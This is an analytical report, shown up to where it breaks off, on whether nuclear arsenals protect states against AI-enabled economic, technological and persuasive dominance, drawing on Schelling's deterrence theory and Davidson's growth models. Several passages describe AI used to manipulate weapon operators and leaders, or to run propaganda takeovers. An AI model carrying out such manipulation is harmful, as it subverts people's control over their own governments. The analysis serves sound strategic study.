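# Whether nuclear deterrence protects a state against non-military forms of AI dominance

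## The question and the argument behind it

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an act by threatening nuclear retaliation that would do the actor more harm than the act would do it good. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and together they held an estimated 12,187 warheads in January 2026 (Kristensen and Korda, 2026, *World nuclear forces*). These states have mainly wanted to prevent military acts, such as invasion or nuclear attack. Progress in AI has raised a different worry. A state far ahead in AI might gain control over a rival without using military force, by outgrowing the rival's economy, supplying technology it cannot do without, influencing its people and leaders, or weakening its government's control at home. The question is whether a nuclear arsenal protects a state against this kind of control.

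Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, doubts that nuclear deterrence protects a state against non-military forms of AI dominance. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of January 2026, he imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", millions of copies of an AI that outperforms Nobel Prize winners in most fields, and asks what one government could do with it. He gives two reasons why the threat of nuclear retaliation might not protect other countries. AI might undermine the deterrent itself by finding submarines, manipulating the people who operate the weapons, or carrying out cyberattacks on the satellites that detect launches. AI surveillance and propaganda might also be enough to take over a country without a "clear moment" when the victims could see what was happening and judge that nuclear retaliation was called for. Amodei allows that such things may prove infeasible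 and that the deterrent may hold, but he thinks the stakes are too high to count on it.

In one of the essay's footnotes, Amodei urges nuclear-armed democracies to make their arsenals more secure, while warning that nobody knows which defences would work against powerful AI. In another, he argues that even if the weapons work, an adversary might attack anyway, because it is unclear that a government would use nuclear weapons against a drone swarm, even one with a substantial chance of conquering the country. A drone swarm is a military threat, but a leader who would hesitate to launch over one would presumably hesitate longer over a mass persuasion campaign.

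Against this stands the view that nuclear weapons cap what any technological lead can achieve, so that, as Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, argue, the winner of the AI race will not "rule the world" if deterrence survives. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.)

### Deterrence and the second strike

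A deterrent threat works by changing the other side's calculations. According to an article from the U.S. Naval Institute (1964), it combines a capability to respond with the enemy's understanding that the response may come, so that the enemy decides it would probably lose more than it gained by acting.

The capability is harder to secure than it looks, because even a large force deters nobody if the enemy can destroy it first. In RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958), Albert Wohlstetter complained that people were treating deterrence as a contest over who had more or better bombers and rockets. One outmoded atomic bomb from an obsolete aircraft might destroy a great many supersonic jets and ballistic missiles. "To deter an attack", Wohlstetter wrote, "means being able to strike back in spite of it." The ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack is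 usually called second-strike capability. President Kennedy's 1961 budget message, quoted in the U.S. Naval Institute article, made it the stated aim of American forces.

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, explained in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours how states protect their nuclear forces from a first strike. Britain relies on submarines alone. Russia and China also move missiles around on large trucks, and the United States spreads its weapons across submarines, silos and bombers. Once two rivals both have such forces, Winter-Levy argued, contests between them depend less on who has more weapons or a bigger economy and more on who will run the higher risk of nuclear war over the issue. This limits how far either can coerce the other. The US economy is about fifteen times the size of Russia's, but American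 leverage over Russia is limited on anything Russians care about enough.

This report assumes that the state's nuclear arsenal survives. Whether AI could find or disable the arsenal is disputed, and Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, is concerned that it could. If so, the answer to this report's question is no, because an arsenal that cannot fire offers no protection.

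According to Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, mutual deterrence requires leaders who are able and willing to retaliate, forces that can strike second, and a punishment the attacker wants to avoid. The assumption here is that the weapons, the communication links and the crews' obedience stay intact, and that the attacker still wants to avoid losing cities. It doesn't cover whether leaders remain willing to retaliate. A rival that could change what leaders want could undermine deterrence without disabling any weapons, and persuading leaders is one of the routes to dominance in question.

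### What counts as non-military dominance

Non-military dominance is the power to decide another state's important choices, gained without armed attack or the threat of it. These choices include who governs the state, which alliances it joins, and what it may build.

Ordinary influence differs from dominance in its result. States routinely lobby, lend, advertise and bargain, and the target can usually still refuse and accept the consequences. Relative decline also differs from dominance in its result. A state whose share of world output falls from a fifth to a twentieth loses influence, but that doesn't mean anyone else has begun to make its decisions, as the Russian case shows. Decline can still lead to dominance, for instance if the state comes to depend on goods that only one country can sell it.

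Dominance gained through military coercion falls outside this question. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, compares a nation with powerful AI facing one three years behind to an army of World War II Marines facing medieval swordsmen. If the swordsmen's king gives way because he would lose the battle, he has yielded to a military threat, even if nobody fights.

Real cases will rarely be purely non-military. Pimpale observes that a decisive advantage need not involve warfare, but that in practice the possibility of war will usually back it. An economic demand from a state with an unbeatable army always carries some threat of force. One way to sort such cases is to ask whether the demand would still succeed if both sides knew that the army would not be used. There is some reason to think that a leader in AI would not use its army against a rival with a surviving nuclear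 arsenal, so the non-military part of the leader's power deserves separate study.

Non-military dominance differs from the more famous term "decisive strategic advantage", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom used in *Superintelligence* (2014) to mean technological and other advantages sufficient for an actor to "achieve complete world domination" (quoted by Davidson in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*). Bostrom's term covers the whole world and any means, including force. Non-military dominance can hold between just two states, so a leader might dominate one nuclear-armed rival and still be far from Bostrom's threshold. Pimpale finds Bostrom's wording vague and substitutes a test, under which an actor has the advantage if it has both the ability and the plausible political will to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology than its own, while its own development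 continues. If an enforceable treaty put advanced AI under one joint project and strongly punished defectors, the countries leading the project would pass this test without explicit violence. The two ideas therefore overlap, since some routes to Bostrom's threshold are non-military.

### Hard cases

The state that leads in AI might ban exports of a vital technology. Amodei wants democracies to deny China chips, chip-making tools and datacentres because, he argues, China is several years behind in producing frontier chips in quantity and those years may be critical. Such a ban uses no force. It leaves China with worse AI than it would otherwise have, but China still makes its own decisions, including how to use that AI. The ban therefore widens the AI lead (the gap in AI capability between the two states) but is not yet dominance. It would become dominance if the sellers could set political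 terms for lifting it and refusing those terms would do China more harm than it could bear.

A naval blockade might keep out the same chips, but it counts as military because ships turn back under the threat of fire from warships. Somewhat oddly, the definition classifies actions by their means and ignores the harm they do. It therefore treats a blockade that stops only luxury goods as military and an export ban that wrecks an economy as non-military. The targeted government may care much more about the harm than about the means.

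Cyber-sabotage of a power grid is the hardest of these cases to classify. It involves no soldiers or explosives, but it can kill hospital patients by cutting off power, and everyone would call it an attack if a missile did the same damage. It seems best to classify such acts by their effects. Sabotage that kills or destroys then counts as an armed attack, however the saboteur got in, and a demand backed by hidden access to the grid counts as a threat of armed attack. Breaking into computers to read their contents remains non-military, which matters because Amodei's surveillance scenario begins with such intrusions. However, the same intrusion can be used for spying or sabotage, and the victim may not know which is intended until the sabotage happens.

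Secretly funding a foreign political party involves no force, though it is often illegal. It usually buys influence at most, because the party may lose, or win and ignore its backer. It amounts to dominance only if a governing party could not stay in office without its foreign backer, both of them know this, and the backer uses that dependence to decide policy.

Buying up a country's leading firms may be legal, with willing sellers. The host government can still block the sales or seize the firms later, so foreign ownership gives power over the state only to the extent that taking the firms back would do the state too much harm. AI could make seizure less useful. A government that seizes a steelworks gets the equipment that makes the steel, but if a company's work is done by models in a foreign datacentre, seizing the company may yield little more than its offices.

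The ban, the funding and the purchases all begin as things that states and firms already do. Each gradually becomes dominance, so there may be no day when the target could say a line had been crossed. Amodei's remark about the missing "clear moment" was about surveillance and propaganda, but it applies at least as well to trade and investment.

### The argument

Amodei gives the thought a sentence or two. Spelled out so that one can test its parts, it runs as follows.

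1. An AI lead can give one state dominance over another without force.
2. Nuclear threats deter only certain kinds of act.
3. The acts that build non-military dominance are not of that kind.

Therefore a nuclear arsenal cannot deter non-military dominance.

4. An arsenal gives no other protection against such dominance.

Therefore a surviving arsenal does not reassure a state that falls behind in AI.

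Reassuring a state here means giving it a well-founded belief that it will stay secure even if it falls behind. The final conclusion matters because states that lack this belief may act on their fear. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect rivals to answer any aggressive bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage. The argument also applies to autocracies, although Amodei is troubled by the threat they pose to democracies. He also wants democratic intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", and a Chinese official who accepted the four premises would have little reason to feel reassured by China's missiles.

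Premises 1 and 4 are the most disputed. Premise 3 is disputed on an important point, and premise 2 is hardly disputed, at least in its general form.

Much of the support for premise 1 actually supports a different claim. Amodei's June essay forecasts that AI will be the dominant source of military and economic power for any nation, and illustrates this by dividing up an imaginary workforce of geniuses. Ten million each go to military strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research, intelligence and general science. Most of this illustration is about how AI could help a nation win wars. The January essay's passages on surveillance and propaganda mainly describe a ruler using them at home, on a population whose phones and news the ruler can reach for years. A foreign government would first have to get that access.

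Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What*, challenges Amodei more generally by asking which capabilities the lead is in, how large it is, and how long it would last. Bauschard also asks how a marginal advantage in frontier models turns into military domination, and why manufacturing, energy, minerals and alliances are left out of the account. Those questions are no easier to answer for economic domination, which also needs factories and power stations. Davidson offers one attempt at an answer, arguing that a leader in AI could outgrow everyone else without aggression or breaking international norms. The word "can" also leaves open how likely dominance without force is. Governments feel reasonably secure despite many remote dangers, so the final conclusion follows only if such dominance is likely enough to worry about.

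People who disagree about nearly everything else here accept premise 2. A threat deters only if the other side believes that someone might carry it out. An article in War on the Rocks explains that this is difficult between nuclear powers because a target with a secure second strike can answer with devastation of its own, which would make carrying out the threat irrational. Goldstein and Salib largely agree, though they defend the protective power of arsenals. American weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the stakes for Americans were too low to make a nuclear threat believable, and Goldstein and Salib doubt that such a threat could stop Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. A threat to retaliate against an invasion of the United States itself would still be believable.

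Premise 3 depends on where the line falls, which may be set by how much is at stake. Winter-Levy gives territorial integrity and regime survival (the continued rule of the present government) as examples of interests for which a state might risk nuclear escalation. A rival that could decide who governs a country would plainly threaten regime survival, and in that case premise 3 looks false. Pimpale similarly argues that any decisive strategic advantage must somehow defeat retaliation, since otherwise the threat of retaliation could deter it as it deters a nuclear attack.

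But the kind of act may matter too. A state can threaten retaliation for an act only if it can specify the act in advance and recognise it when it happens. That is hard to do for a purchase or a persuasive chatbot. A rival can also use salami tactics, taking a large prize in steps too small to fight over. If so, Pimpale's inference needs more support, because a threat that is believable against a missile strike may not be believable against a trade policy. Goldstein and Salib's argument has the same gap. They show that a state that loses the AI race could still defend its territory, but this prevents the winner from ruling the world only if ruling requires taking territory, which is the point in dispute.

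But the lack of a clear moment may favour the leader less than it first appears. Amodei says only that there might be no such moment in a takeover by surveillance and propaganda. *Towards mutually assured cooperation* makes the broader and firmer claim that people will probably recognise the moment at which AI becomes decisive only in hindsight. It concludes that states that fear permanent subordination may consider military options, including nuclear ones, before a rival reaches that point. If states can't tell where the threshold is, they might all fail to defend it, or one of them might act too early.

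Premise 4, that an arsenal doesn't help at all once deterrence has failed, is the most sweeping of the four. Winter-Levy and Lalwani reply that states have a poor record of coercing nuclear-armed opponents by economic and informational means. An arsenal might also help by keeping invaders out while its owner closes its markets and networks to the AI leader. If it does, premise 4 is false as stated.

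## Which acts a nuclear threat can deter

Premise 2 is that nuclear threats deter only certain kinds of act. Those kinds need to be specified, because premise 3 depends on whether they include purchases, export bans and persuasion campaigns. Most of the relevant theory dates from the Cold War, when American strategists tried to work out what their new weapons could protect besides the United States. Their main cases were Berlin and Cuba, but much of their reasoning applies to threats of any kind.

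### What a threat needs

A threat deters by giving its target a choice. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1960) noted that a threat of massive destruction may deter an enemy only if it comes with an implicit promise to spare the enemy if it complies. A rival that expects destruction either way gains nothing by holding back and may strike first.

A nuclear threat can deter an act only if the rival is also able to refrain from it and can tolerate the position that leaves it in. An AI leader could easily comply with a demand to stop buying up another country's telephone networks, but a demand to stop outgrowing that country would be much harder to meet. Its growth comes from millions of decisions by firms and customers, so its government could comply only by holding back its own economy indefinitely, which few governments would agree to do.

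For a nuclear threat to deter an act, both sides must be able to tell whether the act has taken place. Schelling argued that a threat should attach to overt acts rather than intentions, and that the threatener should leave itself as little room for judgement as possible. Retaliation hurts both sides, so if the line is vague, both will want to agree afterwards that nobody crossed it. Where the harmful act is hard to see, the threatener can forbid a related act that is visible, as a law against carrying weapons stands in for one against using them. A government that fears foreign persuasion could hardly forbid "manipulating our citizens", but it could forbid foreign ownership of the AI assistant that most of them use. Ownership is easy to check, but it is much less frightening than manipulation, so a nuclear threat over it is harder to believe.

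The target of an act must also know who is responsible for it. Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, contrasts spy flights with subversion. A demand to stop spy flights is clear, because a single flight breaks it. Subversion is "complex, ill defined, and hard to observe or attribute", so even a demand to stop it altogether is ambiguous. Poor attribution also undermines the promise to spare a rival that complies, because a rival that would be blamed for every protest anyway has little to gain by not interfering.

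Even when an act meets all these conditions, a nuclear threat can deter it only if the rival believes the target would carry out the threat. That depends largely on what the target stands to lose and on whether it is trying to prevent the act or undo it.

### Preventing an act and reversing it

Deterrence aims to keep someone from starting something. Schelling used the word "compellence" for the harder job of making someone do something or stop doing something. If a driver parks across a road, an approaching driver must choose whether to crash, and will normally stop. To make the parked driver move, the approaching driver has to build up so much speed that only the parked driver can still prevent a crash, because threatening one isn't enough.

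Compellence needs a deadline, because otherwise the other side can put off complying indefinitely. It also needs a specific demand, since "go back" leaves open how far. Compliance is also easy to see. The Soviet Union never had to admit that NATO had stopped it from invading Western Europe, but everyone could see it withdraw its missiles from Cuba in 1962. The United States had first tried deterrence there, warning against the installation of weapons. When the warning failed, President Kennedy had to make the next move, with a naval blockade.

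The target of non-military dominance would often need to compel rather than deter. Dependence on a foreign supplier builds up through ordinary purchases, and the target may object only once it can no longer refuse the supplier's terms. It then has to make the supplier give up a position the supplier already holds. Schelling thought a large bomb was poorly suited to this kind of compellence, because nobody believes the threat until the bomb is used, and by then the damage is done.

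A dominant state still has to use its power, which may give the target another chance at deterrence. Suppose a state that leads in AI tells a dependent state to change its government or lose access to the models that run its banks and hospitals. The target knows who made the demand and when, and the dominant state can easily refrain from enforcing it. The target could threaten nuclear retaliation for the cut-off, since its regime's survival is at stake. Amodei's worry about the missing "clear moment" is therefore weaker when dominance works through demands. The worry still applies to persuasion, because a dominant state has no need to make demands of leaders who already want what it wants.

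### Why certain retaliation is hard to believe

Suppose a nuclear-armed state announces that it will launch its missiles if a nuclear-armed rival bans chip exports. Launching would lead to the destruction of the state's own cities and would not bring back the chips. Once the rival has imposed the ban, the only reason left to launch is that the state said it would. Schelling observed that both sides then have an interest in finding a way out of the commitment. In principle no threat is too large, since a threat that works never has to be carried out, but a threat can be so large that the other side ignores it.

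States sometimes make a nuclear threat more credible by making it hard for themselves to stay out of a war. American troops in Europe served as a trip wire. An invader would have had to fight them, and this was meant to convince the Soviet Union that a war there would involve the United States whether or not Americans wanted it to. It is hard to think of a comparable trip wire against a takeover bid.

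If a threat of all-out retaliation is believable only over the largest stakes, rivals may feel free to fight over smaller ones. The political scientist Glenn Snyder set out the classic version of this idea, now called the stability-instability paradox, in 1965. *Revisiting Strategic Stability*, published by Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, describes it as the view that stability at the nuclear level, based on mutual vulnerability, destabilises lower levels of conflict.

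The political scientist Robert Jervis drew a more hopeful conclusion from the same mutual vulnerability. In *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989), he argued that crises should be rare and the status quo fairly easy to maintain, because any crisis might escalate out of control. He also drew on the psychological finding that losses usually hurt more than gains please (d'Ambruoso, *Long Live the (Nuclear) Revolution*, 2021). This gives an advantage to the side defending what it has. In a slow takeover, that advantage may fade because the rival will come to see what it has already taken as its own.

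In Gavin's *Book Review Roundtable*, which revisits Jervis's book after thirty years, Nina Tannenwald notes that the Cold War never became a hot war, but that nuclear-armed states have competed much harder than Jervis's theory implies they should. She reports an argument that Pakistan has provoked India more often since it acquired nuclear weapons in 1998, as the stability-instability paradox would predict. Others reply that Pakistan has not succeeded in taking back Kashmir, which fits Jervis's theory better.

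Snyder and Jervis were mainly concerned with rivals who might fight. The restraint Jervis described comes from the fear that a crisis will escalate. *Just Like Yesterday* (2023), a review of recent critics of his theory, argues that parts of the critics' accounts support the view that this fear is important. But an export ban or an advertising campaign brings no armed forces into contact, so there is little to escalate unless the target adds a military element. If nuclear stability leaves room for border clashes, it should leave even more room for economic and political pressure.

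### Leaving something to chance

Schelling proposed making threats more believable by threatening a risk of war instead of certain war. He called this "the threat that leaves something to chance". If one person in a rowing boat threatens to drown them both unless the other rows, the other won't believe it. Rocking the boat so that it might tip over is more persuasive, because the person rocking it never has to choose to drown. Similarly, a government can mobilise its forces or enter a limited war, and events that neither side fully controls might then lead to a general war.

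A simple rule gives the risk that a defender would be willing to run. Let p be the probability of nuclear war, W the cost of that war to the defender, and L the loss that running the risk would avert. The defender will run the risk only if

p × W < L

Suppose that a nuclear war would do the defender 1,000 units of harm and losing its autonomy would do it 100. Certain retaliation would then be worse for the defender than losing its autonomy, but a risk of war below 10% would be better, because the expected harm would be less than 100. These figures are invented, and real leaders would struggle to put a number on either harm. But the example shows why a state that would never start a nuclear war over something might still run a small risk of one.

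The rival faces a similar calculation. Suppose it would also lose 1,000 in a war and values control over the defender at 50. A risk of war above about 5% should deter it, and the defender will accept up to 10%, so deterrence works. If the rival valued control at 200, it would accept a risk of up to about 20%, and the defender would have to give way first. Winter-Levy called this a "balance of nerves" in the 80,000 Hours interview.

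Threatening a small risk of war is also safer than threatening certain war if the threat fails. Suppose the rival has a one in five chance of going ahead regardless, perhaps because it has misread the threat or can't control its own agents. A commitment to certain war would then have an expected loss of 200, twice the loss from giving up autonomy. A commitment to a 6% risk would have an expected loss of about 31, because the defender would lose 1,000 in 6% of the cases where the threat failed and 100 in the rest. Schelling derived the general result and concluded that the threatener should choose the smallest risk that will work.

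Kennedy had to think about such risks during the 1961 crisis over West Berlin, which Western forces could not have held against a determined attack. Gavin recounts that Kennedy read a memo in which Schelling argued that any use of nuclear weapons there should aim to raise the risk for the Soviet Union, and that destroying military targets was incidental. Gavin sees a serious difficulty with this, because Soviet leaders might have mistaken a limited strike for the start of a general war and launched everything they had. A president who knew this might never have ordered the strike. Gavin still thinks that only the nuclear threat made the defence of West Berlin plausible. His view gives some support to the idea that nuclear risk can protect interests short of national survival, though the danger in Berlin was a military attack.

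Schelling also considered a case closer to economic pressure, in which the Soviet side slowly squeezed West Berlin's transport routes. He suggested that the West might send troops to hold a corridor. The troops might accomplish little themselves, but their presence would create a shared risk of general war. A state under economic pressure from an AI leader could try something similar, perhaps by putting its nuclear forces on alert or harassing the leader's ships. It can't raise the risk merely by announcing that the risk is higher, so it would have to bring military danger into a dispute that had none and keep it there until the leader gave way. This is compellence again, and the state might lose the sympathy of its allies.

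### Cutting the prize into slices

Salami tactics might seem to defeat even this kind of threat. Schelling's example is a child who has been told not to go in the water. The child dangles its feet from the bank, then stands up, then wades, and no step is very different from what its parents have already allowed. *Credible Commitments*, a set of university lecture notes, argues that small enough steps could similarly erode American threats to defend Western Europe with nuclear weapons, without ever triggering the response.

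Taking the defender's autonomy in small slices helps the rival less than this suggests. If the loss is divided into 20 slices worth 5 each to the defender, then by the same rule the defender will run a risk of war of up to 0.5% over each slice. If the rival tries to take all 20 and the defender runs that risk every time, the chance of avoiding war throughout is 0.995 to the power of 20, or about 90.5%. The total risk is therefore about 9.5%, almost the same as the 10% the defender would have run to prevent the whole loss at once.

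Slicing also shrinks the rival's gains. A rival that values the whole at 50 gains 2.5 from each slice, so a risk of war above about 0.25% should deter it, and the defender will still accept a risk of up to about 0.5%. Slicing therefore does not by itself defeat a graded threat, in which the risk of war rises in proportion to the offence.

A rival can defeat a threat that has a threshold by taking what the defender values in small slices. Suppose the defender says it will go to war once its losses reach 50. The rival can safely take nine slices, each worth 5 to the defender. If it takes a tenth, the defender must choose between a war that costs 1,000 and the loss of another 5. Even everything the defender still has to lose is worth only 55. Schelling warned that if retaliation comes only in the "large economy size", a series of small steps may never include an act dramatic enough to trigger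 it.

Slow pressure can get around a threat in much the same way. Schelling gives an example from June 1945, when French forces occupying part of northern Italy announced that they would treat any allied attempt to dislodge them as a hostile act. President Truman told General de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it withdrew. The army depended completely on those supplies, and it withdrew. France had no nuclear weapons at the time, but it is not obvious how they would have helped against a country that had only stopped sending supplies.

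Slicing also works if the defender overlooks some slices or can't tell who took them. If it responds to only two in five, the rival's average risk falls to 0.2% a slice, which is too low to deter it. The defender can't compensate by running a larger risk over the slices it does catch, because each is still worth only 5 to it.

A graded threat also has a practical weakness, because governments can't produce risk in such small amounts. Schelling compared the brink of war to a slope on which nobody can be sure how likely they are to slip. If the mildest alarming thing a state can do carries a 2% risk of war, the rule allows it only to avert a loss of more than 20, the value of four slices, which brings back the threshold. This matters more when a rival can take smaller slices, and commercial dependence can grow one contract at a time.

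When a rival advances in small steps, smaller punishments can help deter it. Schelling pointed out that a state can punish the first few offences modestly, in ways that do itself little harm, and so make it believable that it will punish the rest. A state losing ground to an AI leader would more plausibly start with tariffs or expulsions than with anything involving nuclear weapons.

### Vague red lines

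The defender may not need to say exactly where its line is, because a rival that doesn't know which slice will provoke a response has to worry about all of them. Schelling suggested that a state without reliable trip wires might do nearly as well with "an occasional booby trap placed at random" and a reputation for sometimes being unreasonable. In the example, a state whose mildest step carries a 2% risk could take that step over one slice in four, chosen unpredictably, which would bring the average risk per slice back to 0.5%. But each time it would accept an expected loss of 20 to save a slice worth 5. A government might do that to protect its reputation, or because its leader had lost patience.

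In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney argues that a threat to sabotage a rival's AI projects can deter even if it is unclear exactly what would trigger it. Similarly, it is unclear exactly what a Russian jet would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but Russia would probably be more aggressive if it knew that nobody would ever shoot. Delaney adds that a state can gradually make its line clearer by starting with cyberattacks and small acts of sabotage, which leave time to negotiate.

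Salami tactics have sometimes misfired. Schelling thought that the Soviet Union had used them in Cuba for a long time without noticing that American patience was finite, and that the Korean War might have begun as an incident meant to stay below the American threshold. These cases support the claim that salami tactics are dangerous, but they fit poorly with the claim that vague threats deter, because in both the challenger discovered the threshold only by crossing it. Missiles and invading armies are also easy to see, and even a vague threat depends on the defender noticing that something has happened.

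AI might make undeclared red lines easier to find. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay posted on an online forum, describes a scenario in which an AI leader builds up its leverage and then demands one concession at a time. Decisions to escalate may depend on domestic politics or personal honour, so a government could tolerate a great deal or overreact to a small provocation. According to the essay, the AI leader's systems would therefore have to simulate or manipulate the people making those decisions.

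A system that could predict leaders this well would undermine threats that rely on uncertainty about what they will choose. Schelling thought it made sense to keep an enemy guessing only if the outcome depended partly on events beyond the threatener's control. Even a rival that could predict a president's every decision would not know whether a frightened radar crew would misread a signal. Threats that rely on the risk of an accident therefore hold up better against prediction, but a state has trouble tying that risk to a trade dispute.

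### Six acts compared

Invasion meets all the conditions. A blockade meets most of them, but its harm builds slowly, so there may be no day on which fighting looks better than waiting. A technology cut-off is similar but uses no military force. A government usually imposes it by official order and can withdraw that order. It is the non-military act that a nuclear threat is most likely to deter, especially if the rival attaches political demands. Pakistani officials have named economic strangulation as a nuclear red line, so at least one nuclear-armed state wants others to believe that economic harm can be serious enough to warrant a nuclear response.

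Market capture is harder to deter because the target's own consumers and firms take part in it, and much of it may happen without government planning. Mass persuasion could put more at stake than a cut-off because it might decide who governs, but the target may never discover it. Slow relative decline is clearly visible in economic statistics, but it may not result from a hostile act.

Premise 3 therefore looks right about market capture and relative decline, and mostly right about persuasion. It is doubtful when a rival uses a severe cut-off to dictate who governs the target. The table lists what the target would be risking war over at each step.

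| Act | Can the target identify it? | Can the target tell who is responsible? | Can the rival refrain? | Stake at each step | Would restraint spare the rival? | Prospects for a nuclear threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invasion | Yes | Yes | Yes | Very large | Yes | Good |
| Blockade | Yes | Yes | Yes | Small at first, then growing | Yes | Fair, if the threat is of a risk of war |
| Technology cut-off | Yes | Usually | Yes | Small to very large, depending on need and on any demands | Yes | Poor for most bans, fair for a crippling one |
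| Market capture | Partly, since sales are visible but the loss of control is not | Partly, since firms and buyers share responsibility | Partly | Small | Doubtful | Poor |
| Mass persuasion | Often not | Often not | Yes | Usually small, but very large if it decides who governs | Doubtful, since the target may blame the rival for home-grown dissent | Poor, unless the target exposes a campaign in time |
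| Slow relative decline | Yes as a trend, but there may be no act | No single actor | Only by limiting its own growth | Small | Doubtful, since the gap may widen anyway | Very poor |

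## Economic dominance through growth and control of AI supply

An AI lead could give one state economic power over another in three ways. The leader might outgrow the other state until that state mattered little in the world economy. It might supply AI systems or chips that the other state could not do without, and then cut them off. Or its firms might buy up the factories, networks and companies that produce the other state's income. The other state would have to use its nuclear threat to forbid a different action in each case.

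### How a lead could compound

Tom Davidson makes the fullest argument about growth in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* (August 2025), though he calls his conclusions tentative. He starts with ordinary exponential growth, under which two economies growing at the same rate keep the same relative size. In recent history, countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years. The American economy is about eight times the size of Britain's, and if both grow at the same rate, it will still be eight times the size in a century.

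AGI could change this by turning labour into something an economy can produce. Today, a country can use extra output to build factories but not to create more workers. If AI systems and robots could do all the work, the country could also turn extra output into more labour, which would produce still more output to reinvest. Growth would then be superexponential, meaning that the growth rate itself would keep rising. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, get a similar result from standard models of research-driven growth. In those models, doubling every input more than doubles output, and growth becomes explosive once a country can add labour by reinvesting its output.

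Davidson illustrates the process with a simple equation for a country's output at time t:

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

Y0 is the country's starting output and k is the strength of the feedback. The growth rate is k times current output, so a country with twice the output has twice the growth rate. Suppose two countries start with outputs of 60 and 40, k is 1/1200, t is measured in years, and the countries neither trade nor copy each other.

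| Year | Leader's output | Leader's growth rate | Laggard's output | Laggard's growth rate | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 5% | 40 | 3.3% | 60% |
| 10 | 120 | 10% | 60 | 5% | 67% |
| 18 | 600 | 50% | 100 | 8.3% | 86% |
| 19.8 | 6,000 | 500% | 118 | 9.8% | 98% |

For the first ten years the laggard might not notice much. Most of the change comes at the end, when the leader's share rises from 86% to 98% in under two years. The laggard never gets poorer, and its output almost triples, but the leader's grows a hundredfold.

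The equation gives the leader infinite output in year 20, but real growth would hit physical limits first. Davidson's argument only requires those limits to come late enough for one country to end up with nearly everything. He thinks output would eventually have to double every couple of years for that to happen, and he finds it plausible that both AI labour and physical infrastructure could one day double in weeks.

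### Trade, self-sufficiency and copying

In practice, countries trade, and those that trade extensively grow together, so the equation applies to the trading bloc as a whole. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it cut itself off, the countries that produce the other three quarters could trade with each other and outgrow it. A country can therefore outgrow the rest of the world only if it, or a trading bloc it belongs to, starts the period of superexponential growth with more than half of world output.

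Davidson thinks that an AI lead could raise the United States' share of world output above half. Britain's share grew eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a similar rise in American output relative to everyone else's would give the United States about 70%. The comparison is rather loose, because Britain's share rose from about 1% to about 8% over four centuries, and a country with 1% has much more room to multiply its share than the United States does with 25%. A bloc is a stronger candidate for a majority share, because the United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output. This suggests that a nuclear-armed state that fears being outgrown has a non-military defence, which is to keep trading with enough of the world.

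No country makes everything it needs, however. Firms in many countries carry out the steps of chip production, and a United States that stopped trading would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about chip-making machines. Davidson imagines a sudden break that cuts every country's output to a third. A leader with more than half of world output would still have more than half afterwards. The leader could also separate gradually, or use the threat of a break to negotiate terms that preserved its lead. But this argument assumes that a break would hurt every country equally. If the leader's output fell from 60 units to 20 and the other countries' combined output fell from 40 to 25, the leader would lose its majority, and its threat to stop trading would be much less frightening.

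The objection that worries Davidson most is technological diffusion, the spread of a leader's technology through trade, copying, hiring or theft. Followers can copy what the leader had to discover, which is partly why Japan and China grew faster than the United States for long periods of the twentieth century. For example, a buyer can take a robot apart to learn how it works, and a customer with access to a model can train another model on its answers.

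Commerce would spread the technology even without theft. American AI would be worth most when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, and most of those are abroad. Davidson pictures American AI systems telling German workers how to build advanced robots with machines that German factories already have. Those robots could then build more robots in Germany. To stop this, the American government would have to forbid many profitable sales, making the country poorer for a while to gain a larger share of the world later. Davidson expects such an effort only in special circumstances. The United States and its allies might extend their existing controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries, or a small group might seize power in a coup and use obedient AI to run the government and the economy.

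If AI made the leader's research a hundred times faster, foreign competitors with only human engineers would finish copying a product long after it was obsolete. Competitors with good AI of their own should be able to copy faster too, and copiers start with more clues than inventors do.

The leader's share depends heavily on the length of the delay. In the example above, the laggard follows the same path as the leader ten years later. If copying kept it only two years behind, the leader's share would be 55% in year 10, 67% in year 18 and 92% in year 19.8. If the leader grows at a steady rate g, its output is (1 + g)² times that of a follower two years behind. At 3% growth the ratio is 1.06, a barely noticeable gap. At 30% it is 1.69, and at 100% it is 4, which gives the leader 80% of their combined output. To have 99%, the leader would have to grow about tenfold every year. The laggard is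 therefore outgrown only if growth is very fast and copying fails to shorten the delay.

The last objection is that one bloc's success sets a precedent for a smaller bloc to form within it. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. If 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. Anyone invited into the first bloc should therefore worry about being left out of the next. He doubts that this worry would stop a bloc whose members shared an ideology, such as democracy, or a single country whose government could prevent part of it from breaking away. A nuclear-armed laggard might still exploit it by trying to persuade the leader's weaker partners that they would be left out next.

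### Whether growth will be that fast

Most economists expect much slower growth than in the example. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) surveyed economists, AI company staff, AI policy researchers, the public and forecasters with strong track records. The median respondent in every group expected American output to grow by 2.5% a year, a little above official forecasts. The economists forecast growth of only 3.5% a year even in a scenario of rapid progress, in which by 2030 AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and compresses years of research into months or days. They gave that scenario a 14% chance on average and thought it would make the American economy 25% larger in 2050 than it would otherwise be.

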